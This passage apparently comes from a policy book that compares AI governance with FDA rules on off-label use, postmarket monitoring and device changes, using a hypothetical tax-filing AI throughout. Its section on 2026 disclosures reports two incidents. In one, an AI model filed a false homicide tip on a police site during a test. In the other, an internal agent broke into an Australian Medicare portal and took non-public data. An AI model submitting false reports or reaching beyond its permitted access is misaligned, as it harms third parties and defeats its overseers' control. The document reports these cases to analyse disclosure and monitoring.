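The off-label share of use varied widely by drug. It was 83% for gabapentin, an anticonvulsant, and 81% for amitriptyline, an antidepressant. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, reports that only 4% of the off-label use of psychiatric drugs had strong support. Diabetes drugs were the only class in which most off-label use was well supported.

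These figures are 25 years old, and some of the uses may have gained evidence since. A lack of evidence for a use also doesn't mean that the drug harmed anyone. Somebody had to follow the patients to find that out.

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 patients of primary care clinics in Quebec, who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The clinics' electronic record let doctors enter the reason for each prescription and the outcome of the treatment, which most medical records link less directly. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence.

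Patients had 19.7 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, compared with 12.5 for approved use. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the risk was 44% higher for off-label use than for approved use. It was 54% higher for off-label use without strong evidence. For off-label use with strong evidence, it was 10% higher, which could be due to chance.

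The last result is imprecise, because the data are consistent with anything from a 12% lower risk to a 38% higher one. The absolute difference is also modest, at about one extra adverse event for every 116 years of off-label treatment before adjustment. The researchers counted only harms, so a drug that caused more side effects may still have been worth taking.

Off-label patients may also have been more fragile to begin with. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, the commentator Dreischulte suggests that this may be why drug companies left such patients out of their trials. This fragility probably explains some of the difference in adverse event rates. If it explained all of it, we would expect well-supported off-label use to look about as risky as other off-label use, and it didn't.

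An AI system's permitted-use statement, like a drug or device label, will lag behind the evidence. Good independent tests will support some uses outside the statement, while other uses will have no evidence behind them. A developer who treats all these uses the same will be too strict with the well-tested ones or too lax with the untested ones.

### What a company may say

The restriction on off-label promotion is based on a product's intended use. If a company promotes a product for a new purpose, the FDA can conclude that the company intends it for that purpose. Selling it without approval for that use is then illegal.

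The current rule on how the FDA establishes intent is in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021). The agency may consider any relevant evidence, including advertising, spoken remarks by the company's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Some commenters wanted the FDA to look mainly or only at promotional claims, and it refused. One of its examples is a device named "CardioCalm", a name that implies an effect on the heart regardless of the instructions.

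Under the rule, the FDA won't treat a company as intending an unapproved use solely because the company knows that healthcare providers use its product that way. It may still combine that knowledge with other evidence.

Courts have argued over how far the government can go in punishing the promotion of unapproved uses. Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for certain symptoms of narcolepsy. In 2005 a doctor who was secretly cooperating with investigators recorded him recommending it for fibromyalgia and agreeing that it could be used for chronic pain. A jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce.

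In December 2012, over one judge's dissent, the Second Circuit threw out a pharmaceutical representative's misbranding conviction because it violated his right to free speech. The court concluded that the government "cannot prosecute pharmaceutical manufacturers and their representatives" for speech promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug (quoted in Brownlee, Taylor and Gould, 2012, *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds*).

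The FDA reads *Caronia* narrowly. In its view, the government can't make the sales pitch itself a crime, but it can use the pitch to prove that the company was selling the drug for an unapproved purpose. The agency points out that the court that decided the case later confirmed it had left this possibility open.

Another federal appeals court, the First Circuit, accepted this kind of argument in 2023, in a case against two former executives of the device maker Acclarent. Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms Convictions of Former Acclarent Executives Related to Off-Label Promotion* (2023) explains that the company sold its Stratus device for delivering steroids, a use the FDA had neither approved nor cleared. Tyler writes in *U.S. v. Facteau* that the court relied mainly on an earlier Supreme Court decision that lets prosecutors use a defendant's words to prove intent. Justia's *United States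 v. Facteau* (2023) reports that the court also rejected the executives' argument that the term "intended use" was too vague to support a conviction.

Companies have legitimate reasons to tell doctors about off-label uses, since doctors will prescribe off-label anyway and should know the evidence. The FDA guidance of January 2025 describes how to do it safely. A company may send healthcare providers published journal articles, clinical guidelines or extracts from reference works, along with its own summary of them. The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company must include the information a doctor needs to judge their weaknesses. The company shouldn't send a study whose flaws make it unreliable, even if it discloses them.

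A company that follows these recommendations can expect the FDA not to treat the material, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance covers only communication with professionals who prescribe or administer the product to individual patients. It also excludes some kinds of marketing, including celebrity endorsements, emotional appeals, gifts and jingles, according to McCarter & English's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products*. The guidance is final, but the FDA says it is not yet in force because the White House budget office still has to decide on its paperwork requirements.

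### Demonstrations and advertisements for AI

AI developers often demonstrate their models doing things that their policies restrict. Suppose an executive of the tax company uploads a landlord's papers at a launch event and the system completes the return on stage. Under a rule like the FDA's, the demonstration would be evidence that the company intends the system for landlords, even though its permitted-use statement excludes rental income. An advertisement featuring a landlord or a button in the app labelled "Add a rental property" would also be evidence.

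A disclaimer in the terms of service would not cancel any of this. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how developers of large language models use their terms to shift responsibility for legal advice onto users. If a developer's terms rule out unsupervised legal advice but its advertisements show somebody using the model to settle a dispute with their landlord, most people will believe the advertisements, and it would be reasonable to hold the company to them.

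Research should face fewer restrictions. A developer that tests its model on rental returns should publish the results, good or bad, even if landlords aren't yet allowed to use the model. The FDA has long had a similar policy for scientific conferences, where it doesn't treat a truthful presentation about an unapproved use as evidence of intent if the setting isn't promotional. Such a policy would cover a table of error rates in a technical report, but not a billboard showing only the best number from that table. The tax company could also send accountants the full results and explain the weaknesses, much as the 2025 guidance allows drug companies to write to doctors.

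A developer's permitted-use statement is only a promise unless a law or contract backs it. The two court cases suggest that such a law, if Congress passed one, should prohibit selling the system for an unapproved use and treat the demonstration as evidence of that offence. A ban on the demonstration itself would be much easier to challenge.

### When the user isn't a doctor

The law lets doctors prescribe off-label because they have the training to weigh the evidence, a licence that a state board can take away, and liability if they are careless. They can also examine the patient and change the treatment if it goes badly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug, or uses a tax program for a kind of return it wasn't designed to handle, may have none of these safeguards.

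To test what happens when a model answers customers directly, Lopez-Martinez generated 14,300 questions about 35 products with known off-label uses and put them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. His software flagged 15.4% of the answers for recommending an off-label use. Developers have replaced that model many times, so the figure is only of historical interest, but a patient can still learn of an off-label use from a chatbot and never discuss it with a doctor.

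*Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a student article in a Vanderbilt law journal, argues that doctors can use AI devices off-label but may not understand them well enough to make an informed decision about doing so. A doctor trying a heart drug on a new kind of patient can reason from how the drug works, but to judge an image-reading program, the doctor would need to know which patients and scanners the training data came from, and medical school doesn't teach that.

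Ordinary users are in an even weaker position. Participants in the MHRA workshop of February 2026 thought that these users may not know what a product has been validated for, or notice when it goes beyond that. They suggested that clinicians and the health system could act as "smoke detectors". That might work for a health app whose users also see a doctor. But a landlord with an incorrect tax return has only the tax authority to catch the error, and its letter may arrive a year or two later with a penalty.

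The wording of the FDA's intended-use rule reflects the same concern. A company isn't taken to intend an unapproved use just because it knows healthcare providers are using its product that way. This protection doesn't extend to a company that knows consumers are doing so on their own. That limit seems right for AI as well. A tax company that can see 10,000 landlords using its system can't claim that a professional made the decision for each of them.

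An AI developer can usually see what its model is being used for, whereas a drug maker ships its product to pharmacies and has little idea what any particular patient takes it for. Xyrem was unusual because the FDA let only one pharmacy, in Missouri, distribute it nationally, so that somebody could identify patients who had side effects. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is in a similar position to that pharmacy with every user. It can often recognise a use outside the stated purpose while it is happening and refuse to continue.

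Monitoring has limits. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't see what people do with their copies. Some business customers pay for a promise that the developer won't keep their data. Detection software also makes mistakes. When people checked a sample of 2,000 answers from the 2024 test, about one in seven of the software's flags were mistaken, and it had missed about one in five real cases. Newer filters are presumably better, but any filter will turn away some legitimate users and let through some people it should have stopped.

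### Four ways to respond

If a client who sold shares last year tries to use the tax system, the company can block or warn the client, restrict such use to qualified people, or allow it and record what happens.

The permitted-use statement requires *blocking*, with a handover to a human preparer. This is the safest choice if the client accepts the handover, but some clients will go to a general chatbot instead, as the MHRA workshop's participants feared. The careful company would then lose those clients, who would no longer have the protection.

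Whether blocking helps therefore depends on where people go next. Suppose the system would get 10% of these returns wrong, a human preparer 5% and a general chatbot 20%. If the company blocks 1,000 clients, and 900 go to a preparer and the rest use a chatbot, about 65 returns will be wrong, compared with 100 if it had let everyone through. If only 300 go to a preparer, about 155 will be wrong. With these figures, blocking reduces errors only if more than two-thirds of the clients go to a preparer.

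Companies will be tempted to use this argument to justify anything, since there is nearly always a worse product somewhere. The argument's weak point is the 10% figure, which the tax company doesn't know because it hasn't tested the system on share sales. But it can ask its blocked clients where they go instead. If most go to a chatbot, a cheaper handover would probably do more good than a looser rule.

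*Warning* costs the company almost nothing and leaves the choice with the client. It works best when the client can act on the information. "This system makes mistakes" is useless, but "We have not tested this on share sales, and the most likely mistake is using the wrong purchase price" gives the client something to check, if they understand how the purchase price is used. Many won't, and others will click past the warning. The main drawback is that warnings shift the risk to the person least able to judge it, so they are suitable only where mistakes are small and easy to correct.

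*Allowing qualified users* is the option closest to off-label prescribing. An accountant could use the system for a landlord's return and take responsibility for the result. The company would have to check credentials, and because most American states don't license tax preparers, it would need to decide which qualifications count. It should also tell those users how the system tends to fail, since an accountant who knows tax law may not know that the model misreads certain forms. This option wouldn't help people who came to the system because they couldn't afford an accountant.

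Qualified users can also be careless. In the American prescribing figures, trained and licensed doctors wrote most of their off-label prescriptions with little or no evidence to support them. Restricting a use to professionals means the user has the ability and the duty to judge it, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

*Allowing and recording* produces evidence that the other responses don't, and the company might later cite it to support a new permitted use. But a log of 5,000 share sales shows only that people used the system for them. The Quebec researchers could compare kinds of prescription because they knew the reason for each one and what happened to the patient. The tax company would need to learn whether the returns were correct, probably by paying experts to check a sample and asking clients about any later letters from the tax authority.

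Recording also has a downside for the clients, who are testing the product without having signed up for a study, and whose financial records the company now has a reason to keep. They should know that the use is untested and agree to the follow-up. Even then, testing a use this way is hard to justify when a mistake could do serious harm. For example, nobody should find out whether a chatbot can adjust insulin by letting patients try it and recording how many need emergency care.

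The tax company would probably do best to block members of the public who sold shares from using the system, let accountants use it on their behalf, and record how those returns turn out. If independent researchers had already tested the system on share sales and found few errors, the company could reasonably let the public use it with a specific warning while it prepared its own test.

### Exceptions for individual cases

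Sometimes a general rule is right and a particular person still has a good case for an exception. The FDA handles this for unapproved drugs through *expanded access*, often called compassionate use, which lets a patient take an experimental drug outside a clinical trial. The conditions are strict:

- The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening condition and no comparable or satisfactory alternative.
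- The possible benefit justifies the risk.
- Supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval.
- A doctor takes charge of the treatment and reports on it, the patient gives informed consent, and somebody on an ethics board reviews the plan.

The maker must also agree, since the FDA can't force a company to supply the drug. In an emergency, the agency can authorise treatment by phone and receive the paperwork afterwards, so strict conditions don't have to mean a long wait.

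AI companies make exceptions too. In its October 2025 usage policies, OpenAI prohibited national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", so a government agency could ask OpenAI to approve such a use.

In expanded access, the FDA and the ethics reviewers have no financial interest in the answer, and the maker may charge only enough to recover certain costs. OpenAI's clause resembled this procedure but left the decision to the company that would earn money from saying yes. The clause also gave no criteria, though OpenAI's principles of July 2026 have since supplied some, such as appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

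A more serious difference is who bears the risk. A patient who asks for an experimental drug is the one who will take it, and can refuse. If an intelligence agency uses an unreliable model to decide whom to investigate, the people it wrongly suspects never agreed to that risk and may never find out. Expanded access is justified largely by the patient's consent, but the people at risk can't consent in many of the AI uses for which customers are most likely to seek exceptions.

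The comparison works better for the tax company. Suppose a client with a small foreign pension has a deadline in three days and can't find a preparer. The company could let the system prepare that one return if the client understands that nobody has tested it on foreign pensions, and if an outside tax adviser agrees that an imperfect return is better than a late one. The company would charge no more than its costs, end the permission once the client had filed, and later check whether the return was correct.

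Such exceptions have to stay rare. The rules on expanded access protect clinical trials, because patients who can easily get a drug have less reason to join a trial, and the company has less reason to finish one. An AI company could similarly avoid ever testing a use by approving one customer after another. An exception for one business customer may also cover a million users, in which case it isn't really an individual exception. If the tax company receives hundreds of requests about foreign pensions, it should stop granting exceptions and test the system on foreign pensions.

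## Monitoring a permitted use

Suppose the tax company finds no serious errors in 3,000 test returns and gets permission to drop the reviewer. In the filing season its system prepares 30,000 returns a month. At the permitted rate of 1 serious error in 1,000, about 30 clients a month will lose more than $500 or face a penalty. If the rate rises to 3 in 1,000, about 90 clients a month will, and the original test can't reveal the change. The rate could rise because clients start sending worse photographs or because the supplier replaces the underlying model.

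*Postmarket monitoring* means collecting and analyzing evidence about a product after it is in use. The FDA has done this for decades, with mixed results.

### Reports, health records and required studies

Much of what the FDA learns about a product in use starts with a report that somebody sends in. For years the agency kept drug reports in one database, FAERS, and device reports in another, MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which took over the drug reports immediately. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*, MAUDE's replacement was scheduled for May, and the seven databases the FDA is merging cost about $37 million a year to run. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that the launch doesn't change what companies must report, so reports in the new system have the same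 weaknesses as the old ones.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reporting rules for devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, but only 5 if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Importers and facilities such as hospitals also have reporting duties. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

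Such reports are useful for spotting rare and striking injuries, such as liver failure in a healthy young patient, but much less useful for working out how common a problem is. The FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the agency can't use them to calculate how often an event occurs, because people may not report events and the agency doesn't know how often each device is used. Fifty reports would be alarming for a device used 10,000 times, but probably reassuring for one used 10 million times.

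The reports are also not meant for judging whether the rate of adverse events has changed, according to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. If reports double in a year, the device may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or publicity may have led more people to report problems.

Companies also report badly. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in which researchers found that the FDA had allowed some manufacturers to send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. The researchers estimated that this left at least 12,000 adverse events uncounted.

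The FDA's Sentinel system avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. Insurers and health systems search their own records for the agency and send back summary results. The records include patients who took a drug without trouble as well as those who were harmed, so the FDA can calculate how often the harm occurs. But Sentinel misses any harm that never leads to a diagnosis or a bill. It also works better for drugs than for software, because an insurance claim for a scan seldom identifies the program that analysed it, let alone the version.

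The agency can also order a company to study a product after approval if reports and health records wouldn't settle a question about a serious risk. Such a study can have a proper comparison group, but it examines only a risk that somebody already suspects. It can also take years, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period.

A company that runs its own AI system has an advantage over the FDA because it knows how many times people have used the system. The tax company can calculate an error rate by dividing errors by returns. Outsiders can do this only if the company publishes both numbers, so publishing them should be a condition of the permission.

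### AI devices after clearance

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Several groups of researchers have studied what happened to these devices after authorisation and found that the records are poor.

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood sugar monitor with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may have been the most diligent about reporting, so these aren't necessarily the worst products. (The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but its breakdown by product doesn't support this.)

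All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The missing locations matter especially for AI because a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals. Two reports recorded a death, and neither person reporting had blamed the device.

The report form also suits AI poorly. It covers malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but an AI model that does worse on one ethnic group hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense. A doctor who sees one wrong result can't tell whether it belongs to a pattern. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to make the reporting system capture problems such as unstable algorithms and shifts in the patient population, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

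Recalls also provide evidence about devices in use. A recall may mean that a company corrects a product without removing it from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

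Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 903 devices. Companies recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures. Hardware made a bigger difference, as companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software sold alone.

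So missing validation is probably a warning sign, though Lee and colleagues' figure of 2.8 may overstate its importance. The low figure for software alone offers only limited reassurance, because somebody has to notice a fault before a company can recall a product, and a broken pump is easier to notice than a program that overlooks slightly more tumours than it used to. A company may also fix its software in an ordinary update without calling it a recall.

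In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice in any of the 18 European countries they searched. An outsider relying on these sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) similarly found that more AI devices had been recalled (5.8%) than had any reported adverse event (5.2%).

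Monitoring would still be necessary even with stricter testing before sale. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on high-risk therapeutic devices, which face the FDA's most demanding review. More than a third of those approved over a decade had a serious recall, and the researchers found no consistent features that would have identified the recalled ones in advance.

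### Benchmarks, sampled review and drift

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 on generative AI suggests three ways to look for problems without waiting for a complaint. The tax company could use all of them:

- *Repeated benchmarking* puts the system through the same kind of examination it passed before launch, with the same pass marks. It is cheap enough to run every night. It shows whether the system has changed, but not whether the clients have, since the test cases stay the same while real clients start sending different documents.
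- *Sampled review* has independent experts check a random selection of real cases. In medicine these would be clinicians who read what patients typed and what the device replied. This is the only one of the three that measures the error rate on actual work, and it is also the most expensive.
- *Drift detection* watches for changes in what goes into the system or comes out of it. The company could track the share of photographed forms, the average refund and the number of clients passed to a human preparer. Nobody needs to know the right answers, so the company can check every return. But a change isn't necessarily an error. Refunds also move when Congress changes the tax rules.

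There are two main kinds of drift. In *covariate shift*, the cases change. A system tested on office workers might gain thousands of clients with three part-time jobs each. In *concept drift*, the right answer to the same case changes, as when a new standard deduction alters the tax on an identical salary. Drift detection methods are good at detecting the first kind but can miss the second entirely, because the tax forms look normal while the system keeps using last year's deduction.

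The FDA also asks whether a second AI system could do some of the monitoring. Hall Render notes that the agency would want somebody to evaluate that system too. An AI monitor could read all 30,000 returns a month and pass the suspicious ones to an expert. Experts would still need to check some returns at random, as with an AI judge before launch.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA has asked how to divide the work of monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for a device's safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate it. Providers would benefit from that arrangement, but a hospital using a rented AI tool usually can't see the tool's inner workings or its results elsewhere,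 so the developer has to do most of the monitoring. The hospital can add information the developer can't see, such as what later happened to the patient.

### When the supplier changes the model

A company that rents its model may not know when to check for a change. Lenz says that current device quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative AI product may get worse without any distinct change by its maker. If the supplier swaps the model, the tax company's own change records will have no entry for it.

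Even if a contract fixes the model version, the company should check that the supplier keeps to it. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change by a cloud supplier. In its 2026 paper, the agency raised much the same problem with the whole industry as an open question.

Suppose the company picks 300 difficult returns, of which the system normally gets about 270 right. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so chance alone may move the nightly score by about five. A score of 266 would mean little, but 250 would almost certainly mean that something had changed. The company can also compare the answers one by one. If the score is still 270 but 40 of the answers differ from the night before, when two or three usually do, the model has probably changed, and it may have become worse at other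 returns even though it hasn't become worse at these 300.

After such a warning, the company can rerun its full benchmark and compare the result with the pre-launch result. Meanwhile, it could go back to the old version, if the supplier still offers it, or bring back the human reviewer for a few days.

### An alarm rule for the tax system

Nightly tests use prepared cases, so the company also needs to audit real returns. Suppose it checks 2,000 at random every month and treats six or more serious errors as an alarm.

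At the permitted rate of 0.1%, a monthly audit should find two serious errors on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, the chance of finding six or more is about 1.7%. If six errors trigger an alarm, a system that is performing as permitted would set off a false alarm about once every five years.

If the error rate triples to 0.3%, the average rises to six a month. The chance of finding six or more is then about 55%. The second month's audit has the same chance of catching the problem, so the chance of an alarm within two months is about 80%. In the other 20% of cases, the company would still not know after two months, and about 120 clients would have suffered serious errors beyond the permitted number.

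Lowering the threshold to five errors would raise the monthly chance of detection from 55% to about 71%, but false alarms would come about every year and a half. A larger sample improves detection without that cost:

| Returns audited each month | Errors that set off the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of catching a doubled rate in one month | Chance of catching a tripled rate in one month | Chance of catching a tripled rate within two months |
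|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 55% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 11 | 1.4% | 42% | 88% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 18 | 1.4% | 70% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If an expert charges $100 to check a return, 2,000 returns cost $200,000 a month and 10,000 cost $1 million. The middle row looks like the best value for a company with 30,000 returns a month, but that audit would probably still miss a doubled rate in the first month. A permission that depends on detecting small changes quickly needs either a very large audit or extensive use of the cheaper methods.

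Most Americans file between late January and mid-April, so a monthly audit gives the company only about three chances a season to catch a rise in errors. The company should spread the checks over the month and act as soon as it finds the sixth error, even if that happens on the 12th. For a product that people use all year, it could also keep a running total over six months. With 12,000 returns and an alarm at 20 errors, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%, and the chance of catching a doubled error rate is about 82%.

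Drawing returns at random from all clients avoids the clustering by employer that can weaken a test before launch. But a serious fault that affects only a small group of clients may barely change the overall error rate. Suppose an update makes the system misread one payroll provider's wage form, so that a tenth of that provider's clients get a seriously wrong return. If the provider's clients make up 2% of all clients, the overall rate of serious errors rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%. The company should look at what the errors have in common as well as how many there are. Three errors from the same payroll provider justify a phone call, even though three is well below the number that triggers the alarm.

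The auditors will also miss some errors. If they catch only 80% of the serious ones, the chance of catching a tripled rate in one month drops from 55% to about 35%. The company can measure how many they miss by planting errors, as it would for its reviewers, and lower the threshold to compensate.

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and what happens to the permission depends on what the company finds. The company should choose the threshold before the season starts, because a manager who sees six errors in March, at the busiest time of the year, will be tempted to raise it to seven.

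### Errors that surface late or never

The audit works because an expert can usually tell whether a simple return is correct on the day the system prepares it. The main exception is income that the client forgot to mention. By the time the tax authority writes about that income, the company has probably changed its model more than once. It should record which configuration prepared each return so that it can tell which one the letter is evidence about.

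Many clients never get a letter. If the system leaves out a deduction, the client overpays and has no reason to complain, so complaints will come mostly from people whose returns claimed too much. A company that relied on complaints could make its product look better by making it more cautious about claiming deductions, even though more clients would then overpay.

Errors are harder to detect in other uses. An employer that screens job applicants with an AI system sees only how the people it hired perform, so it can discover that it hired badly but hardly ever that it rejected someone good. A lender has the same problem with the people it turns down. An asylum seeker whom an official wrongly sends home may be unable to report the mistake.

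For such uses the developer has to create the evidence deliberately. An employer could pick 200 rejected applications a month at random, have experienced recruiters judge them without knowing the system's decision, and perhaps interview some of the applicants. This measures disagreement with recruiters, who also make mistakes, but it is far more informative than an absence of complaints. If nobody can find a way to detect the errors that matter most, low complaint figures are almost no evidence that the system is reliable, and that is a good reason to keep the human reviewer.

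### Reading people's records

All of this requires someone to look at what users give the system. An auditor who checks 2,000 tax returns learns 2,000 people's incomes. The loss of privacy is greater in medicine. When the FDA asked its outside advisers how to monitor generative AI devices, their suggestions included a periodic review of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, according to RAPS. People tell a mental health chatbot things they haven't told their families, and some would stop if they knew a stranger might read the conversation.

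The agency has also asked how organisations handle privacy when they combine performance data from many places, according to CITI Program. One approach is Sentinel's, in which the holders of the records search them and pass on only totals. Similarly, a hospital could have its own staff check a sample of an AI tool's answers and send the developer the number of errors and a description of each kind, without quoting any patient. A business customer that forbids the developer to keep its data could do the same.

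The tax company could remove names and addresses before the audit, since an expert doesn't need them to check the arithmetic. It should also tell clients about the audit when they sign up. Letting them opt out is kinder but makes the results less reliable, because people with complicated or embarrassing finances would probably opt out most often, and the system may well do worst on their returns. As a compromise, the company could let clients refuse a human auditor but not an automatic check, and report how many refused. If a third refused, nobody should treat the measured error rate as the true one.

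### Two slow disclosures in 2026

Finding a problem is of limited use if the people affected don't hear about it. In two incidents in 2026, they didn't hear for nearly twelve weeks. Both incidents arose from the developers' own tests and internal work rather than from customers using a product, so the developers had all the records.

On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form there suggesting that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website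 received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

The spam filter prevented any harm here, but it also removed the best chance that the police would notice the problem themselves, because to them the message was just more junk mail. Only Anthropic could have identified it as the work of an AI model.

The other case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent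 had seen patients' records.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | About 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 1 |
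| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 8 |

The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Each delay has a different remedy. The first was a failure to detect, and an automatic alarm for agents breaking into outside systems might have cut it to hours. The second was a failure to report, which a deadline could shorten. Under the FDA's timetable for devices, 29 days would just meet the ordinary limit but far exceed the five-day limit for urgent cases.

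A deadline that starts when a company learns of a problem doesn't limit how long the company takes to discover it, and slightly favours companies that don't look for problems. The tax company's permission should therefore also limit how long a serious error can go unexamined, for instance by requiring the company to finish each week's audit within the following week.

The Australian government caused the last delay. OpenAI had sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. A developer and the authority that receives its reports should agree on a named contact in advance and test that the contact responds.

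## Widening a permitted use

Suppose the tax company gets through its first filing season without an alarm. It now wants to accept clients who have dividends, and its supplier has released a model that makes fewer mistakes. The FDA treats a new use, such as accepting dividends, differently from a changed product, such as a system running the new model. If the company makes both changes on the same day, it will struggle to work out which one caused a new error.

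### The FDA's routes for change

A company that wants to add an indication to an approved drug files an *efficacy supplement*, which adds new evidence of effectiveness to the original application. The FDA aims to decide on most standard supplements within ten months and on most priority ones within six. Ozempic gained its heart and kidney indications this way. Novo Nordisk could rely on what the FDA already knew about the molecule but still needed trial results for the new benefits.

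Strengthening a warning is much quicker. A drug maker may change the label as soon as the FDA receives the supplement, before the agency approves it. AI developers could copy this by narrowing a permitted use on the day they find a problem and widening one only after somebody has examined the evidence.

Makers of high-risk devices have more routes, because engineers keep altering devices after approval. These are the main ones:

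| Route | What the maker changes | What it normally supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | The indication, or the design or performance in a significant way, where the FDA needs substantial clinical data | A clinical study |
| 180-day supplement | Components, materials, design, software or labelling, in a significant way | Laboratory tests, and sometimes clinical data |
| Real-time supplement | Something minor, which the FDA and the maker can settle in a meeting | Tests by an accepted method |
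| Special supplement | Something that makes the device safer, which the maker may introduce before approval | An explanation and supporting tests |
| 30-day notice | The manufacturing process | A description of the change |

Small changes to an approved device can add up, so a patient may receive one quite different from the one its maker originally tested in people. In *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways*, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 5,829 supplements to 77 original approvals of pacemakers and similar devices. Fewer than a quarter of the 180-day supplements they examined from 2010 to 2012 included new clinical data.

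A device cleared through the 510(k) route needs a new 510(k) for a major change to its intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the maker keeps its reasoning on file. The maker therefore decides, at least at first, whether a change is big enough to submit to the FDA.

None of these routes suits software that its maker wants to update every month. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a maker carry out specified changes later without a new submission. For AI devices, the FDA asks the maker to describe each change, explain how it will make and test the change, and assess the benefits and risks. If a change fails the agreed test, the maker can't release it under the plan.

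Such a plan generally covers improvements within the intended use. UpDoc's maker can use its plan to add Spanish or new brands of insulin, but not to start treating people with type 1 diabetes. To guard against gradual decline, Congress also requires a competitor claiming equivalence to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, because the agency may not have examined later ones.

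For the tax company, a sensible plan might include:

- new layouts of the wage form, if the system reads every figure correctly on 300 forms with that layout
- a Spanish version, if it passes the same benchmark as the English one and a test with Spanish-speaking clients
- corrections to the tax calculator, if a second calculator agrees with it on every test return

The plan should not include tax returns with dividends, because the company hasn't tested the system on them. It also should not let the system file without the client's approval, because that would make the system more independent.

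### What added indications have rested on

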